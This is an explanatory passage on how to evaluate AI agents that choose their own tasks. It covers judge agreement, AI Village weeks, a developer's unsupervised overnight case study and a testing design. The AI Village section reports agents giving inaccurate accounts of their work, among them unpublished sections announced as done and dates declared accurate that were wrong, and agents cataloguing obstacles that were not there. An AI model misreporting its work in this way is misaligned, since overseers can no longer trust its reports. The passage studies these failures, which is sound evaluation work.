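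A separate judge, Claude Opus 5, scored episodes for the four marks of play. It compared runs by three Claude models without being told which model produced each run, and was instructed to count only actions in the world, not what the agents wrote about themselves. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. The score adds up all of an agent's episodes, so an agent that does more tends to score higher. The judge may also recognise a related model's style even with the names removed.

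Some findings don't need a judge. The simulator recorded every position, so it is certain that eight agents stood on the Spire and that Agent 12 never left the ground level. The tower counts are equally certain. But whether a heart made of cubes is play is a matter of interpretation.

Kozachek and Srivastava measured how far such interpretations agree, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

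Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. If they agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Seven people with doctorates in relevant areas of AI and a language model rated the same 289 runs. Kappa was above 0.9 for simple labels such as exploring or ending the run. For how substantial a piece of work was, kappa was only 0.41 between people and the model, and 0.36 between two people. The researchers had revised their categories using this sample, so agreement on new runs might be lower.

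The model was therefore about as good a judge as a second person, but neither could reliably tell whether the work was good. In Szeider's study, agreement was even worse on a more speculative question. Six models rated how much conscious experience each of the 18 histories showed, from 1 to 10, and the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on the rater. The overnight agent's owner can reasonably let a model sort a log into "documentation", "tests" and "idle", but should read a sample of the documentation to judge whether it was worth writing.

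### Agents that chose their own goals in public

In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, agents built on several companies' models use computers, email and a shared chat. People normally set a common goal, but in two of the weeks they told the agents to choose their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes AI Digest's weekly summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies, so details of what the agents did are less certain than what people wrote to them.

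AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) covers a group of agents from 8 to 12 December 2025. In the opening message, each agent was told to choose its own goal and asked for something entirely new, with emptying its email inbox as a suggested side project. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made emptying their inboxes their main project. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the group's activity, and two Claude agents corresponded with people about philosophy.

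Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro spent the start of the week cataloguing supposed faults in their computers, with names such as "Search Bar Resistance", in an "Atlas of Friction". On the second day Adam, one of the organisers, told the agents that the vast majority of unexpected behaviour came from their own mistaken inputs, and that the two Gemini agents were especially prone to misreading this. An agent responded that the project rested on misinterpretations and that it had to change course at once. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a guide whose laws included "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

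The catalogue met every formal condition for a self-chosen project, since the agents had picked it, organised it and kept at it. But their reason for doing it was mostly false. Like Agent 12's belief about jumping, the mistake affected what seemed worth doing as well as how well they did it. Repeating the failed click could have exposed the mistake on the first day, but it took a person who had watched the agents for many hours to find it.

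AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a second such week, which began on 16 February. This time the message urged the agents not to sleep, wait or monitor, so their constant activity is little evidence of whether they would have started work unasked. Many of their projects concerned the Village itself, including an archive of its history, an operations handbook, a directory of its websites and a timeline that grew to 487 events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on cooperation between agents, and acknowledged in the last that it hadn't read most of the series it was summing up.

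The agents' reports were often wrong. One agent announced a new section of the handbook that had never reached the shared site. Another set out to email 34 volunteers and found that it had no contact list. The group declared the dates in its timeline completely accurate, then found 34 events with wrong dates. For weeks the agents believed that only an administrator could publish their web pages, until one read in a comment that this was wrong. But some obstacles were real. Two agents' accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, were invisible to the public, so an owner shouldn't dismiss every complaint about a broken tool.

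The Village has the most realistic setting of these studies and the weakest controls. The agents read one another's messages, joined one another's projects and remembered months of earlier assignments. Their interest in the Village's history might reflect a tendency of the models, a lack of other material, or one popular suggestion in the chat. Each week was run only once, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. The weeks are useful mainly for showing problems that a tester might not have thought to look for, such as the bug catalogue.

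### Developers' reports of agents that direct themselves

Developers also describe their own systems as choosing tasks. This evidence is self-reported, since the developer selects the session, writes the rules and judges the outcome. *GenericAgent* (2026) presents a case study close to the overnight agent, in which a system ran unsupervised for a night. The session began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and nobody gave it an explicit task after that. A preset policy allowed it to inspect, report, build tools and carry out reversible maintenance, but prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes.

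The developers state that the agent selected its work from built-in routines for patrolling the system and improving itself. People had therefore decided when the agent would act, what kinds of work it could do and within what limits, and the agent chose the details. An owner may want exactly that. But the case study supports only the claim that nobody gave the agent a task, not the claim that it set its own direction. Any report that an AI system led a piece of work, whether in maintenance or in research, should identify who chose the question, who could reject the agent's proposal, and who decided afterwards that the agent had led.

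### Testing the overnight agent

The owner most needs to know whether the agent's choice of task depends on the state of the project. As in the formal tests of agency, the owner could test this by changing only the facts. They would make two copies of the project, one with no installation guide and one with a good guide, start the agent many times in each with the same prompt and memory, and count how often it chooses to work on documentation.

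If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the owner would need about 95 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 15 runs, an observed rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

That many runs are affordable if each one is short. Kozachek and Srivastava paid about $0.05 per run, so 190 runs at that rate would cost less than $10. Cloos and colleagues estimate a total of roughly $8,000 for a much smaller number of long runs. Long runs are still necessary to see habits form, false beliefs accumulate and activity fade, so the owner might use many short runs to test which task the agent selects and a few long ones to watch for these changes.

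If the share falls when the project already has a good guide, the agent's choice depends on the project's needs, or at least on something in the files that correlates with them. But the agent might be trying to help new users or merely to fill empty folders. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that settling such questions requires examining a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. It reports decoding a rough map of an agent's position and its goal from those states, and finds that the agent's actions broadly fitted the map. The researchers could check the decoded goal because they knew where the real one was. An agent without a task has no known goal to check against, so for now the owner can learn more by filling the empty folders with blank pages and running the test again.
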